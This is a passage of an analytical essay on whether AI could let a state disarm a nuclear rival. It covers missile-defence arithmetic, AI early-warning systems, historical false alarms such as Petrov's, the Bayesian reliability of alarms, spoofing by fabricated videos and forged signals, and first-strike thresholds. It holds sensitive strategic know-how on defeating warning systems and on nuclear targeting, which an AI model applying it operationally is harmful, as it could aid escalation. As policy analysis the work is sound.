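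However, Pimpale may also assume far more interceptors than the attacker would need. The office's figures imply 780 in orbit for each missile engaged, while Pimpale allows 10,000. At the office's ratio, stopping all 16 missiles from one Russian submarine would take about 12,500 interceptors and cost $275 billion. Cutting the cost by a factor of two to three would bring it to roughly $90 billion to $140 billion, and cutting it tenfold would bring it to about $27 billion. A superpower could probably afford any of these sums, although it would have to replace a fifth of the interceptors every year.

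A bigger problem is that the rival can change its missiles. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, model how the number of interceptors depends on the time available to reach a missile before its engines stop. For missiles launched from a single point, their model implies roughly

N ∝ 1 / [v(t_b − t_r)]²

where N is the number of interceptors, v is their speed, t_b is how long the missile burns and t_r is the delay before an interceptor sets off. Russia's mobile Topol missile burns for about 180 seconds. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that the Soviet Union could build one that burned for only 100, if it accepted a smaller payload. With a delay of 45 seconds, that change would cut the available time from 135 seconds to 55 and require six times as many interceptors, which would cancel most of a tenfold saving.

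Faster software would help the attacker here. If it cut the delay to 15 seconds, the faster-burning missile would require only about four times as many interceptors as the slower one. But Stein and colleagues point out that nobody would then have time to decide whether to fire, and the system might attack a peaceful space launch.

### From design to deployed weapons

AI is already ahead of part of Pimpale's timetable. In the longer essay, Pimpale writes that 2026 models can complete one-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time, and expects models to manage multi-day tasks in the early 2030s. Leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and OpenAI's models have proved several famous mathematical conjectures. This progress is weaker evidence about factories and shipyards, where much of the work is physical.

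Pimpale accepts this limit and refers to Amdahl's law, a formula from computing:

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. Suppose design and software take up 60 per cent of a five-year weapons programme. If AI did that part ten times faster, the programme would still take 2.3 years, and even if that part took no time, the programme would take two. Testing at sea is especially hard to speed up, because engineers who want sonar recordings from both summer and winter have to wait for the seasons.

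Manufacturing depends partly on skills that workers have never written down, so AI cannot easily learn them from text. Pimpale calls this the biggest technical uncertainty for both submarine detection and missile defence. Launching the interceptors could also take years. At one tonne each, 100,000 interceptors would require about 5,700 launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9, and replacing a fifth of them each year would take three launches a day. Pimpale is relying on SpaceX's larger rocket, Starship, to launch them.

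The table compares Pimpale's estimates of how long the leading state would need with how quickly its rival could respond.

| What the leading state builds | Time needed | Possible response | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites that track mobile launchers | At least 1–2 years | Metal mesh over roads, decoys | Weeks to months |
| Satellites, drones and software that find submarines | 2–4 years | Slower and deeper patrols; new submarines | Almost none for patrols; at least 5–7 years for submarines |
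| Large missile defence | 3–5 years | More warheads, decoys, anti-satellite weapons | No estimate |

A rival that anticipated the satellites could cover its launcher routes before the constellation was complete. It could not replace its submarines in that time, so the submarines matter most to Pimpale's case. But Pimpale relies heavily on detecting wakes by radar and hulls by lidar, methods that Stefanick found unpromising against missile submarines on patrol.

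The lead also has to last. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If both countries needed three years to turn the same AI into the same weapons, China would finish seven months after the United States. The gap could widen if AI sped up AI research, as Pimpale expects, but it would have to grow from months to years to make a disarming strike possible.

### Why Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive

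Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in a March 2026 interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours that AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence. They do not deny that AI would help an attacker. Their main point is that the attacker has to succeed against every part of a nuclear force at once, while the defender only has to make the result uncertain.

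They expect AI to help combine faint signals from many sensors at sea, but the rival could sabotage some sensors or create false signals by playing recordings of its submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

On land, Winter-Levy thinks AI could shrink the area an attacker has to search and bomb by orders of magnitude. The rival would not need equally good AI to use the cheapest countermeasures, such as putting netting over roads or driving launchers faster. Pimpale agrees that the first countermeasures would be cheap, but expects the leading state to overcome them and force its rival to use sealed tunnels or electric launchers. By then, the rival could no longer hide its launchers cheaply on ordinary roads.

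AI could help missile defences tell warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn from the rival's missile tests. If the rival knew it was being watched, it could alter those tests to mislead the software. The rival could also avoid missile defences by smuggling in a nuclear weapon or using a nuclear-armed underwater drone, such as Russia's Poseidon.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani are least certain about command systems, meaning the sensors, bunkers and communications that let a government order retaliation. The American system has more than 150 parts. AI cannot make a bunker 700 metres underground much easier to destroy, but it could help hackers disable warning systems or delay launch orders. Winter-Levy thinks such an attack might at least give the attacker more time to complete the rest of the strike. But testing the malware on the real network would risk discovery, and the defender could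 mistake the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack.

Cutting off the government might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. Winter-Levy describes Russia's Perimeter system as designed to retaliate automatically if the leadership is dead. Pimpale says it instead passes authority to officers in a bunker, who then decide whether to retaliate.

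### Simple weapons and dangerous precautions

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, also doubt that AI will easily disarm a nuclear power. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They argue that nuclear weapons may resist it because they are so simple. The first bombs contained no computers, and a weapon that is not on a network cannot be hacked directly. This is a good reason to doubt that a cyberattack could disable the warheads themselves. The argument is weaker for the systems that carry launch orders, which Goldstein and Salib agree might be vulnerable, and it does not address whether AI could help find submarines.

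They also worry about what a government would do if it thought its arsenal was becoming vulnerable. It might let more people order a launch, or build a system that fires automatically unless someone keeps sending it a coded signal. In the most extreme case, it could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. Each measure would make deterrence harder to defeat but increase the risk of an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war.

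Goldstein and Salib conclude that if deterrence holds, the country that wins the race to AGI will not rule the world. It could still win conventional wars in other countries, as long as it did not threaten a nuclear rival's survival. They expect such wars to become more common.

### Would the rival see it coming?

Pimpale and his critics largely agree that a visible build-up would give the rival time to respond. Thousands of interceptors in orbit would be hard to disguise, and Pimpale admits missile defence is difficult to build in secret. Some sensors might be easier to hide. Pimpale suggests the United States could secretly add radar to future Starlink communications satellites, though a single spy could expose the plan.

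Better analysis would be the hardest improvement for a rival to detect, because a government could run a new model on satellite images and intercepted messages it already had, without launching or building anything. Winter-Levy thinks this could open a larger window for attack than a military build-up would, because the rival might not know it had to respond.

An attacker that relies on secret improvements in intelligence has to find almost every weapon, because it has no large missile defence to stop the rest. If it builds the missile defence first, its rival has several years to add missiles and put more submarines to sea. Pimpale's argument holds only if the leading state keeps developing new countermeasures faster than its rival can change its forces, and the slow steps in manufacturing and testing make that difficult.

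Winter-Levy and Lalwani say they would worry much more if AI advanced faster than rival states could adapt. The clearest case is a fast take-off, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. A slower advance could have the same effect if the rival's bureaucracy failed to react. Perry World House reports that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang similarly fear that superintelligent AI could make a disarming strike possible for a time. Winter-Levy expects some delay even then, because the attacker's military would need time to test the technology and change its plans.

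### How certain would a president have to be?

Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the American president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to trust both the system and a strike that nobody could rehearse against the real target. Pimpale replies that missile defence makes complete certainty unnecessary, since it can intercept a few surviving missiles.

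The defence would still have to be extremely good. If one Russian submarine survived and fired its 16 missiles, a defence with a 90 per cent chance of stopping each missile would have only about an 18 per cent chance of stopping them all. At 99 per cent per missile, the chance would be 85 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would require about 99.7 per cent per missile. These figures assume that interceptors fail independently, but an unfamiliar decoy could defeat every one.

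Some people think a strike could matter without being perfect. Winter-Levy distinguishes the classic theory of mutual assured destruction, in which destroying 90 per cent of an enemy's weapons gains little, from "damage limitation", which has long been American policy. Supporters of damage limitation see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. A president who agreed with them might take a less reliable AI system seriously, especially if war already seemed unavoidable. But in peacetime, when the surprise attack Pimpale describes would have the best chance of working, the same president would be risking two cities without a war to justify it.

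## Does AI make warning of an attack more reliable?

Preparing a large nuclear attack takes time, and satellites can detect much of the work. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union kept no bombers on runway alert, and only 15 to 18 per cent of its missile submarines were at sea. Readying the rest might have taken several days, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. An attack with the whole force would therefore have produced warning signs. A smaller attack might not have, because about 95 per cent of the Soviet missiles in silos could launch within minutes.

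Analysts call an event an indicator if it is more likely when a rival is preparing to attack than when it is not. To find indicators, they record what is normal at a base and then look for changes.

| Indicator | Why it might precede an attack | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile launchers leave their garrisons | The attacker expects retaliation against the garrisons | An exercise, or fear of being attacked |
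| More submarines leave port | More missiles can fire, and fewer are stuck at the pier | An exercise, or the end of repairs |
| Fuel moves to missile and bomber bases | Aircraft, trucks and some missiles need it | Routine deliveries |
| Radio traffic rises or stops | Commanders are sending orders or imposing silence | An exercise, or new equipment |
| Warheads leave storage | Crews are about to mount them on missiles | Maintenance, or fear of being attacked |

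### What software now does with indicators

In July 2021 US Northern Command, which defends North America, ran the third of its Global Information Dominance Experiments. Defense One's *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* (2021) describes a scenario in which a rival such as China or Russia threatened a supply route such as the Panama Canal. Software pooled data from satellites, radars, undersea sensors and intelligence agencies, and machine learning searched it for changes. General Glen VanHerck, who led the command, gave The Independent and other reporters the example of tracking the number of cars in a car park, where a change from the usual number might indicate unusual activity.

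The sensors already existed, but VanHerck said in The War Zone's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence* that an analyst might never have opened some of their images. Computers could examine those images within minutes, he said, and this gave "days of advanced warning". A scenario can show how quickly software raises an alarm, but not how many false alarms it would raise in an ordinary year.

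A secret Pentagon effort to spot launch preparations in North Korea became public in 2018. Stewart (2018), in *Deep in the Pentagon, a secret AI program*, reported that it was one of several classified projects, and that the Trump administration wanted to more than triple one project's budget, to $83 million. Officials hoped that earlier notice would leave time for diplomacy or for destroying the missile before launch. Outsiders cannot judge how well the projects worked.

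The Pentagon now wants software that does more of the analysis. The Defense Innovation Unit's request to companies, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), describes a system that would combine live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports. The system would have to display results within five seconds of receiving the data and attach a confidence score to each alert. The alerts could go to an analyst or feed an automated process.

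Some companies already sell forecasts. Rhombus, which has a $200 million Air Force contract, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 and got about 25,000 right, according to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*. That 78 per cent success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. There has been no nuclear attack since August 1945, so a system that always predicted none would have been right every day since then without being able to warn of one.

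### RYAN, the Soviet attempt

In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began using a computer model for strategic warning called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The model held about 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, and its builders reportedly chose the factors they thought had decided the Second World War. They fixed American power at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. They considered 60 safe, wanted 70, and treated 40 as the critical threshold; by 1984 the score was 45.

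Even a perfectly accurate score would have been poor evidence of an attack. The KGB assumed that the United States might strike once it was far enough ahead, so its model measured Soviet weakness, not American intentions. The Advisory Board suspected the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. It found no evidence that they had tied the score to any war plan.

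From 1981 Soviet officers abroad also collected indicators, in Operation RYAN. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes the operation using the files of the East German secret police, which include a catalogue of 292 indicators. Officers were to watch the White House car park, the stocks in blood banks and the movements of senior officials. Some items, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, reflected how the Soviet bloc would have prepared for war.

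KGB officers had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it, according to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain. Their reports alarmed Moscow, which asked for more. Fischer finds no sign that the KGB ranked the indicators or decided how many would amount to a warning. A modern neural network could have weighted the indicators better, but it would still have been trained on reports written to meet a demand for bad news.

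The catalogue listed large exercises as possible signs of attack. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put its air forces in Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The officers running the exercise did not respond with an alert of their own. The Advisory Board thought they were right, but noted that they had decided on instinct, without guidance.

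Historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. American intelligence concluded in 1984 that they saw no real danger of war, but the Advisory Board and a CIA study (1997) judged that their fear was largely genuine. Fischer thinks they were nervous rather than terrified. In 1981 the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, privately told an East German minister that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one.

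### The false alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet software reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch from the United States, and a few minutes later it reported several more. The crew on duty, under Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but could not see any missiles in the satellite's picture. Petrov told the higher command centre that the alarm was false. Investigators reportedly found later that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives the most careful account of the incident.

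Petrov doubted that the United States would attack without warning, or that it would start with so few missiles. The satellite system had also entered service only nine months earlier, and Petrov knew it produced false alarms. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar showed nothing unusual.

Podvig considers the danger of the Petrov false alarm somewhat exaggerated, although Petrov is popularly credited with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig writes that the system had already sent the alert up the chain automatically, whereas the Arms Control Association repeats Petrov's statement that he refused to pass it to Moscow. At least three higher levels of command would have assessed the alarm, and Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching.

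A false alarm would be more dangerous in a country that launches on warning. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* warns that as China acquires this option, it will face the same kinds of false alarms that the United States and the Soviet Union did.

### Why two kinds of sensor have to agree

Under an American rule called dual phenomenology, two kinds of sensor must confirm a missile attack. Infrared satellites give the first report, and radars later detect the missile itself. Unusual sunlight can trigger a false alarm in an infrared sensor, but it does not produce a radar echo. If each kind of sensor raised a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and their errors were independent, both would do so on the same day only about once in 2,700 years. Requiring both sensors delays confirmation by some minutes and slightly raises the chance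 of missing a real attack.

*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines rules issued in 2011 by US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces. According to the rules, no setting of the warning system can eliminate false reports. The rules give priority to accuracy in reporting attacks on North America. For attacks on American forces abroad, they allow more false reports in exchange for speed, because shorter-range missiles arrive so soon. In peacetime, an operator in the regional system has to take two separate actions to release a report, but in a crisis the site commander may reduce this to one.

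A second sensor is little help when false data enter the system after the sensors. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) recounts that on 9 November 1979 American missile crews received warning of a massive Soviet attack because software for simulating an attack had somehow got into the live warning system. In January 1978 a Soviet radar commander ran a training program to impress a visiting official, and the higher command centres received an alarm about a Chinese attack. The warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

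People can also misinterpret a real event that several sensors have correctly detected. In January 1995 Russian radar apparently raised an alarm over a research rocket from Norway, and a second sensor would only have confirmed that a rocket was flying. This is the usual problem in strategic warning. If launchers leave their garrison for an exercise, cameras, radar and radio receivers can all correctly show that they have left without showing why.

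### How often would an alarm be right?

The chance that an alarm is right depends on how likely an attack was beforehand:

P(attack | alarm) = ph / [ph + (1 − p)f]

Here p is the chance, before any alarm, that on a given day a rival is preparing an attack, h is the share of real preparations that the system detects, and f is the share of days without preparations on which it raises a false alarm.

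Suppose a rival is preparing an attack on one day in 100,000, and a warning system detects 99 per cent of preparations but raises one false alarm per 1,000 quiet days. Over 100,000 days, it would raise about one real alarm and 100 false ones, so about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real. The table holds the detection rate at 99 per cent and varies the frequency of attack preparations and the false alarm rate.

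| Situation | Chance of attack beforehand | False alarms on quiet days | Chance that an alarm is right | Chance of attack if there is no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 10 million |
| Crisis | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 91% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Crisis in which the rival takes precautions | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | 17% | about 1 in 9,400 |

The same software is almost useless on an ordinary day but would be excellent in a crisis if its false-alarm rate stayed the same. The rate would probably rise, because a frightened rival disperses launchers and sends submarines to sea whether or not it plans to attack, and software trained on peacetime activity would flag both moves. Even if it stayed at a peacetime rate of one false alarm per 20 days, a two-week crisis would have about an even chance of producing at least one.

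People must also judge how likely an attack was before the alarm, because there is no record of nuclear surprise attacks from which to estimate it. A government that put the chance at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100 would conclude that the alarm in the second row had a 50 per cent chance of being right, not 91 per cent.

A 17 per cent chance of nuclear attack is still too high to ignore. After studying the war scare, the Advisory Board recommended that analysts set out each plausible explanation and estimate both how likely it was and how dangerous it would be to wrongly reject it. A single confidence score of the kind the Pentagon wants would cover only the likelihood.

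### How each side's precautions alarm the other

Suppose two rivals each estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that the other is preparing to attack, and each sends extra submarines to sea as a precaution. Each side's software treats such a surge as nine times as likely before an attack as at other times, so both estimates rise to about 0.9 per cent. Both governments then disperse their launchers. If the software gives the dispersal the same weight, the estimates rise to 7.5 per cent. If it also gives the same weight to crews taking warheads out of storage, the estimates reach 42 per cent, although neither government has planned an attack.

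The factor of nine is the mistake. It might be right for an unprompted surge, but a country that has just seen its rival's submarines leave port will probably send out its own whether or not it plans to attack. If it is equally likely to do so either way, the surge is not evidence of a planned attack and the estimate should not change.

The software can make that correction only if it has data on what its own side's forces have just done. American analysts in the 1980s often lacked this information. Officials told the Advisory Board that they could not match secret American operations with the Soviet activity that might have been a response. More data about the Soviet Union would not have solved this. Governments may be reluctant to put their most secret operations into a system that many analysts can search.

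Surveillance can also alarm the country being watched. CSIS's *Advanced Situational Awareness and Implications for Integrated Deterrence* gives the example of North Korea, which might assume that any American surveillance aircraft in its airspace was hunting its nuclear missiles, whatever the aircraft's real task.

### Spoofed warning

An attacker can avoid triggering a warning by making its preparations look routine. Someone can also create false signs of an attack, sometimes by accident. For example, a country might protect its launchers by keeping hundreds of decoy transmitters in storage until a crisis. Switching them on would cause a sudden rise in radio traffic, which its rival's software may well be designed to detect as a sign of attack.

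Something similar happened during the Soviet war scare. The FBI told the Advisory Board that American agencies had used double agents to pass the Soviets documents about military programmes. Moscow was asking its officers at the time for evidence of plans for a pre-emptive attack, and the Soviet side could have read some of the documents as such evidence.

Generative AI makes it easy to fabricate a video of missile trucks leaving a base. A government could check the video against its own satellite images, but might not be able to do so for some hours. The risk of a false alarm is greater if the software counts copies as separate reports. Suppose three reports are each five times as likely before an attack as at other times. If they are independent, they raise a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack to about 11 per cent. If all three come from one video, the chance should rise to no more than about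 0.5 per cent. The Defense Innovation Unit asks that its software record where data came from, but this would help only if the software could trace all three reports to the same video.

Experiments have shown that people can fool image-recognition software. In one that Stewart describes, MIT students got a Google classifier to label a plastic turtle a rifle. Hiding or imitating a launcher would be harder, since printed patterns designed to fool such software have mostly done poorly in recent outdoor tests. Someone trying to cause a false warning might therefore rely more on forged documents and fake radio traffic than on images.

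### Would people overrule the machine?

American policy is to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use, according to a 2025 statement by the head of Strategic Command quoted in *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026).

That helps only if the human judges the alarm independently. Suppose an officer checks the alarm that is right 17 per cent of the time against other evidence, and rejects 90 per cent of false alarms and 5 per cent of real ones. The alarms the officer accepts are then right about 66 per cent of the time. If the officer usually defers to the software and rejects only 10 per cent of false alarms, the figure stays at about 17 per cent.

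Soviet crews were often sceptical of alarms. In the mid-1970s a fault automatically sent about 30 missile-force command centres an order to go on alert, and Podvig reports that only one obeyed. Podvig thinks the warning system's poor reliability helped, because operators had learned to doubt it. Better software could weaken that habit, because a crew whose system raised one false alarm every three years would have little practice in recognising one.

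Experiments on nuclear automation offer only indirect evidence about deference to automated warnings. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, asked British members of parliament and the public about a fictional Russian nuclear threat. The public thought accidental nuclear use was more likely if an automated system would carry out the threat, but the politicians showed no such difference. This might mean that politicians worry too little about machine error, but the experiment was about launching weapons and did not test whether anyone would believe a false warning.

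The US Air Force's targeting test is more direct evidence about the software, which reported 90 per cent confidence but was right perhaps a quarter of the time. An officer who saw only the confidence score would have had no reason to doubt the software.

### What better warning can do

AI can also remove some false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes Northrop Grumman software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect unusual sensor behavior. These programs might have helped during the 1983 false alarm, when the crew's own checks found nothing wrong.

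Longer notice gives leaders more choices. VanHerck told Breaking Defense that earlier warning could help to avoid a war. A government that expects days of notice also has less reason to keep its missiles ready to launch within minutes. Newer sensors could also cover gaps left by the ageing radars that watch the Arctic approaches to North America. According to CSIS, those radars were not designed for hypersonic gliders, which can manoeuvre around them.

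The Soviet Union had seven early-warning satellites in September 1983, so losing two could have left a serious gap, whereas a constellation of several hundred could lose two with little effect. The ability to absorb losses matters because many warning satellites also support conventional forces. CSIS points out that an enemy might attack them for that reason alone, and that the victim could mistake the attack for an attempt to blind it before a nuclear strike.

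The most dependable benefit of AI warning is probably reassurance. Suppose the chance of attack on a given day in a crisis is 1 in 100. If the system detects 99 per cent of preparations, a day without an alarm lowers that chance to about 1 in 10,000, even if false alarms are frequent on other days. The New Republic reports that, according to Rhombus officials, the company once helped calm a clash between India and Pakistan by showing that apparent nuclear preparations at Pakistani bases were something else.

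The reassurance from a day without an alarm depends on the rival being unable to hide its preparations. If the system detected only half of them, the chance that the rival was preparing an attack would fall only from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 200. The reassurance also applies only to attacks that need visible preparation. The peacetime surprise attack that Pimpale considers most feasible would rely partly on submarines already at sea, so a lack of unusual activity at bases would not rule it out.

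## When would fear of losing its forces push a state to strike or launch first?

A government that expects to lose most of its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack may act on an alarm that a more secure government would ignore. It may even attack first, although neither side wanted a war. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published in 1960) uses a burglary to illustrate what he calls the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and each knows that the other has the same fear.

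### Does fear feed on itself?

In Schelling's numerical example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being the victim of a surprise attack −0.5. Each side also has some chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. Both sides know these numbers and otherwise act on calculation. If the chance is 20 per cent on both sides, holding back has an expected value of 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so neither attacks on purpose. Fear of attack doesn't change either side's choice while both chances are below 50 per cent. If one side's chance rises above that, the other does better by attacking, and the first side, knowing this, attacks too.

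Fear can grow gradually if leaders are nervous or their warning systems are imperfect. A side that thinks an attack is more likely will act on weaker evidence, so it is more likely to attack over a false alarm. The other side then has reason to act on weaker evidence too. Suppose each side starts with a 1 per cent chance of attacking by mistake and adds half the chance it sees of the other side attacking. Both settle at 2 per cent. If each adds nine-tenths, they settle at 10 per cent, and if each adds all of it, both chances keep rising.

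### A threshold for striking first

Pre-emption means striking first in the belief that the enemy is about to strike. Let R be the damage a state expects to suffer if it strikes first, D the damage if the enemy does, and p the chance that the enemy will strike. Striking costs R. Waiting costs pD on average, if peace costs nothing. The state therefore strikes when

p > R/D

Suppose a state would suffer damage of 100 if the enemy attacked first (D) and 90 from retaliation if the state struck first (R), because most of the enemy's weapons would survive. The state strikes only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that an attack is coming. If better sensors let it destroy most of those weapons first and R falls to 30, the threshold falls to 30 per cent.

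In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) called this threshold the "critical risk". His version also covers a state that expects damage L even without a nuclear war, for instance because it is losing a conventional one. The threshold then becomes (R − L)/(D − L). If R is 30, D is 100 and L is 20, the threshold falls from 30 per cent to 12.5 per cent.

How much sensors lower the threshold depends on how damage grows with the number of warheads that land. The first 50 would destroy the largest cities, and later ones would add less damage. As a rough illustration, suppose n warheads cause a fraction 1 − e^(−n/50) of the maximum possible damage, and the enemy starts with 1,000 warheads.

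| Warheads that survive and retaliate | Threshold for striking first |
|---|---|
| 500 | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 86% |
| 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 18% |

Under this assumption, being able to destroy 90 per cent of a large arsenal hardly changes an attacker's incentive to strike. The incentive becomes strong only when the attacker can destroy nearly all of it.

The threshold falls mainly for the state with the better sensors. A state whose weapons are exposed gains little by striking first unless it can destroy much of the enemy's force. China, for example, could not prevent retaliation by American submarines, so its R would be close to its D.

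Some weapons give both sides more to gain by striking first. Ellsberg's example was a plan to put unprotected American missiles in Europe. They would add little to retaliation, because a Soviet surprise attack could destroy them, but they would do great damage if the United States fired first. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) similarly compared the harm a side would face if it struck first with the harm it would face if it waited. It found no undue instability between the superpowers, but warned that cutting the number of weapons without improving how each side based them could reduce stability.

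### What the model leaves out

The model compares only striking now with never striking, but a real government can usually wait an hour and look again. Suppose R is 30, D is 100, and there is a 35 per cent chance that the enemy will attack during the crisis, including 2 per cent in the next hour. Under the model, the government should strike, since 35 is above the threshold of 30. But suppose new satellite images will show within the hour whether an attack is coming. If the government waits for them and strikes only if they show one, its expected loss is 0.02 × 100 + 0.33 × 30, or about 12, compared with 30 for striking at once.

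The arithmetic also treats mass death as an ordinary loss. If each unit of damage is a million deaths, then under the model a leader should accept 30 million certain deaths to avoid a 35 per cent chance of 100 million. Few leaders would accept that trade, since not striking would leave a 65 per cent chance of no war. Davis (1989) notes in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* that political leaders care enormously about avoiding the destruction of even a small part of their country.

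However, some of the omitted factors make war more likely. Davis wrote short scenarios that ended in a first strike, and found that most of the reasoning in them involved desperation or fatalism. A leader who has decided that total war is inevitable will not wait for more satellite images before striking. The scenarios were invented, so they show how a leader might reason but not how often leaders would reason that way.

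### Four responses to vulnerability

Pre-emption is the most extreme response because the state acts on a prediction that its enemy will attack. Under launch on warning, the state fires only once it has warning that enemy missiles are in flight, so it can start a nuclear war only if the warning is false.

A state can launch on warning only while its sensors and command system work. According to Defence24's *Launch on warning*, China has at least three early-warning satellites and at least seven large radars, and losing one satellite could blind the whole system. This makes the network fragile and a tempting target. Even so, China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024, which the Pentagon sees as preparation for launching from silos on warning, The Washington Times (2025) reports.

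Early dispersal means moving launchers and submarines out of their bases before an attack. It is the only one of the four that requires no decision to use nuclear weapons, and a government can reverse it.

Pre-delegation gives commanders advance authority to launch if they lose contact with the leadership. It makes killing the leaders less useful to an attacker, but it also allows more people to start a war. If each of ten commanders has a 0.1 per cent chance of launching wrongly in a crisis, the chance that at least one does is about 1 per cent. Davis adds that commanders may have poorer information than national leaders and may see their job as completing a mission.

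### The hours before dispersal

Exposed forces are in the greatest danger just before they disperse, because they are still easy to destroy and the enemy knows they soon may not be. In the example of the government that could wait an hour, R was 30 because the enemy's launchers were still in their garrisons. If they disperse during that hour and R rises to 90, the expected loss from waiting is 0.02 × 100 + 0.33 × 90, or about 32. Striking at once, with an expected loss of 30, now looks slightly better.

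The first vehicles to leave can start this countdown, because dispersal also looks like preparation for an attack. The danger falls again once the launchers have hidden. Dispersing at the start of a crisis, when p is still low, is therefore much safer than waiting until war seems close. Keeping some launchers in the field all year is safer still, but it wears out vehicles and crews and exposes warheads to accidents and theft.

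Persistent surveillance could undermine this solution. Gerald Brown, a former US State Department analyst, said that China fears AI would let the United States attack quickly once any weapon left its hiding place or began to move. *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, relays his remark from a New York Times investigation. A government that believed this might leave its launchers in their tunnels and plan to launch on warning instead.

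### Why belief can matter more than capability

A government acts on its own estimates of R, D and p, and all three could be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026, Texas National Security Review) describes three stages of trust in a new technology. People first expect too much of it. After disappointments they trust it too little, even as it improves, and with experience their expectations come to match its performance.

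In the first stage, which Horowitz considers the most dangerous, an attacker may overrate its ability to find launchers and take more risks in a crisis, and warning officers may accept a false alarm. In the second stage, officers might ignore software that has correctly identified a false alarm. Horowitz gives the example of Union generals in the American Civil War, who kept muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available.

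A state that hides its nuclear forces can also overrate its rival's technology, and the rival cannot easily correct the mistake. The United States could show China a satellite, but it could hardly prove that it has no secret software that can find Chinese launchers in the images. American boasts about AI would make reassurance harder. For this reason, an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute advises officials to tone down claims about AI wonder weapons.

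Chinese military writing suggests that this fear exists whether or not AI can actually locate a state's forces. A New York Times investigation published on 23 November 2026 reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and found growing concern that American AI could expose China's missiles. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) points out that the investigation does not show that AI can already locate those missiles.

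Doubt can also discourage an attack, as Geist's argument for deception implies, but it would do less to restrain a frightened defender, who might launch on an uncertain warning.

### Conventional operations that endanger nuclear forces

A state can threaten its enemy's nuclear weapons without meaning to. Horowitz and colleagues use the term inadvertent escalation for a deliberate act that a state doesn't know crosses its enemy's red line. About a third of China's mobile launchers for intermediate-range missiles are nuclear. If the United States destroyed 150 of these launchers in a conventional war over Taiwan and could not tell the nuclear ones from the conventional ones, about 50 of those destroyed would be nuclear on average. Chinese leaders might conclude that a disarming strike had begun.

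Better sensors make such mistakes more likely because a state can find nuclear weapons without looking for them. Sisson expects surveillance systems built for other purposes to track nuclear forces as a by-product.

In *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Trinkunas and Lin worry that an attacker might deliberately destroy nuclear forces with conventional weapons, assuming the victim would hesitate to respond with nuclear ones. India's May 2025 strikes on Pakistani bases with nuclear missions drew no nuclear response, but they did not hit most of Pakistan's launchers.

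### Reasons to doubt that vulnerability leads to war

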